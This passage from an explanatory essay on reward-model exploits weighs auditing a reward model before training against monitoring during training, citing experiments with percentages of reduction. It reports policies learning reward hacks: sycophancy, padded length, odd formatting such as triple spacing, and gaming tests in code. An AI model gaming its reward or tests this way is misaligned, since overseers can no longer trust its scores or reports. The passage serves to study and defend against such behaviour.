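Supporters of early audits can point out that many exploits are visible from the start. In Baldo and colleagues' counseling task, the average reply triggered more than four of the listed faults at the end of ordinary training, almost three times as many as at the beginning, which implies an average of about one and a half before training. An auditor reading those early replies could have noticed stacked questions and long restatements, then checked whether the reward model favored these faults. Searches like the one that found triple spacing in Skywork-V2 take little compute compared with a training run.

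Monitoring, by contrast, can only detect an exploit after the policy has begun to use it, a limit that Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires a second model to check every response. Some uses of a reward model, such as filtering a dataset, involve no policy training to monitor.

The case for monitoring is that a fixed sample can't reveal some exploits. Before training, almost no replies began with "Okay", and an auditor would have had little reason to test the word "galactic". If a habit is harmful only when repeated, an auditor can't see the harm until the policy repeats it. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, and correcting the known flaws didn't prevent new ones.

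Beigi and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Retraining the reward model before the final policy run eliminated 73% of the increase in sycophancy, 79% of the increase in length and 46% of the increase in test gaming. Using the Auditor during the run eliminated 93%, 92% and 73%, respectively. Early correction thus achieved much of the reduction, especially for sycophancy and length, while checking responses during training made the most difference for test gaming in code.

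Both methods in that comparison depended on the Hacker, which had already searched for exploits during a training run. Reading a fixed sample of responses would probably have revealed fewer exploits. The evidence therefore supports adding a trial run to an audit. Auditors would train a small policy with a weak drift penalty, read its highest-scoring responses as they change, and correct the reward model before the main run. They would still need to monitor the main run, because its policy may be more capable than the trial policy and will train for longer.

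It is unclear how many exploits a careful reader could predict without a trial run. Baldo and colleagues' lists would make a good test. Auditors could read responses from the starting policy, write down which habits they expect the reward model to encourage, and compare their predictions with the 20 penalties that Dynalize later produced.
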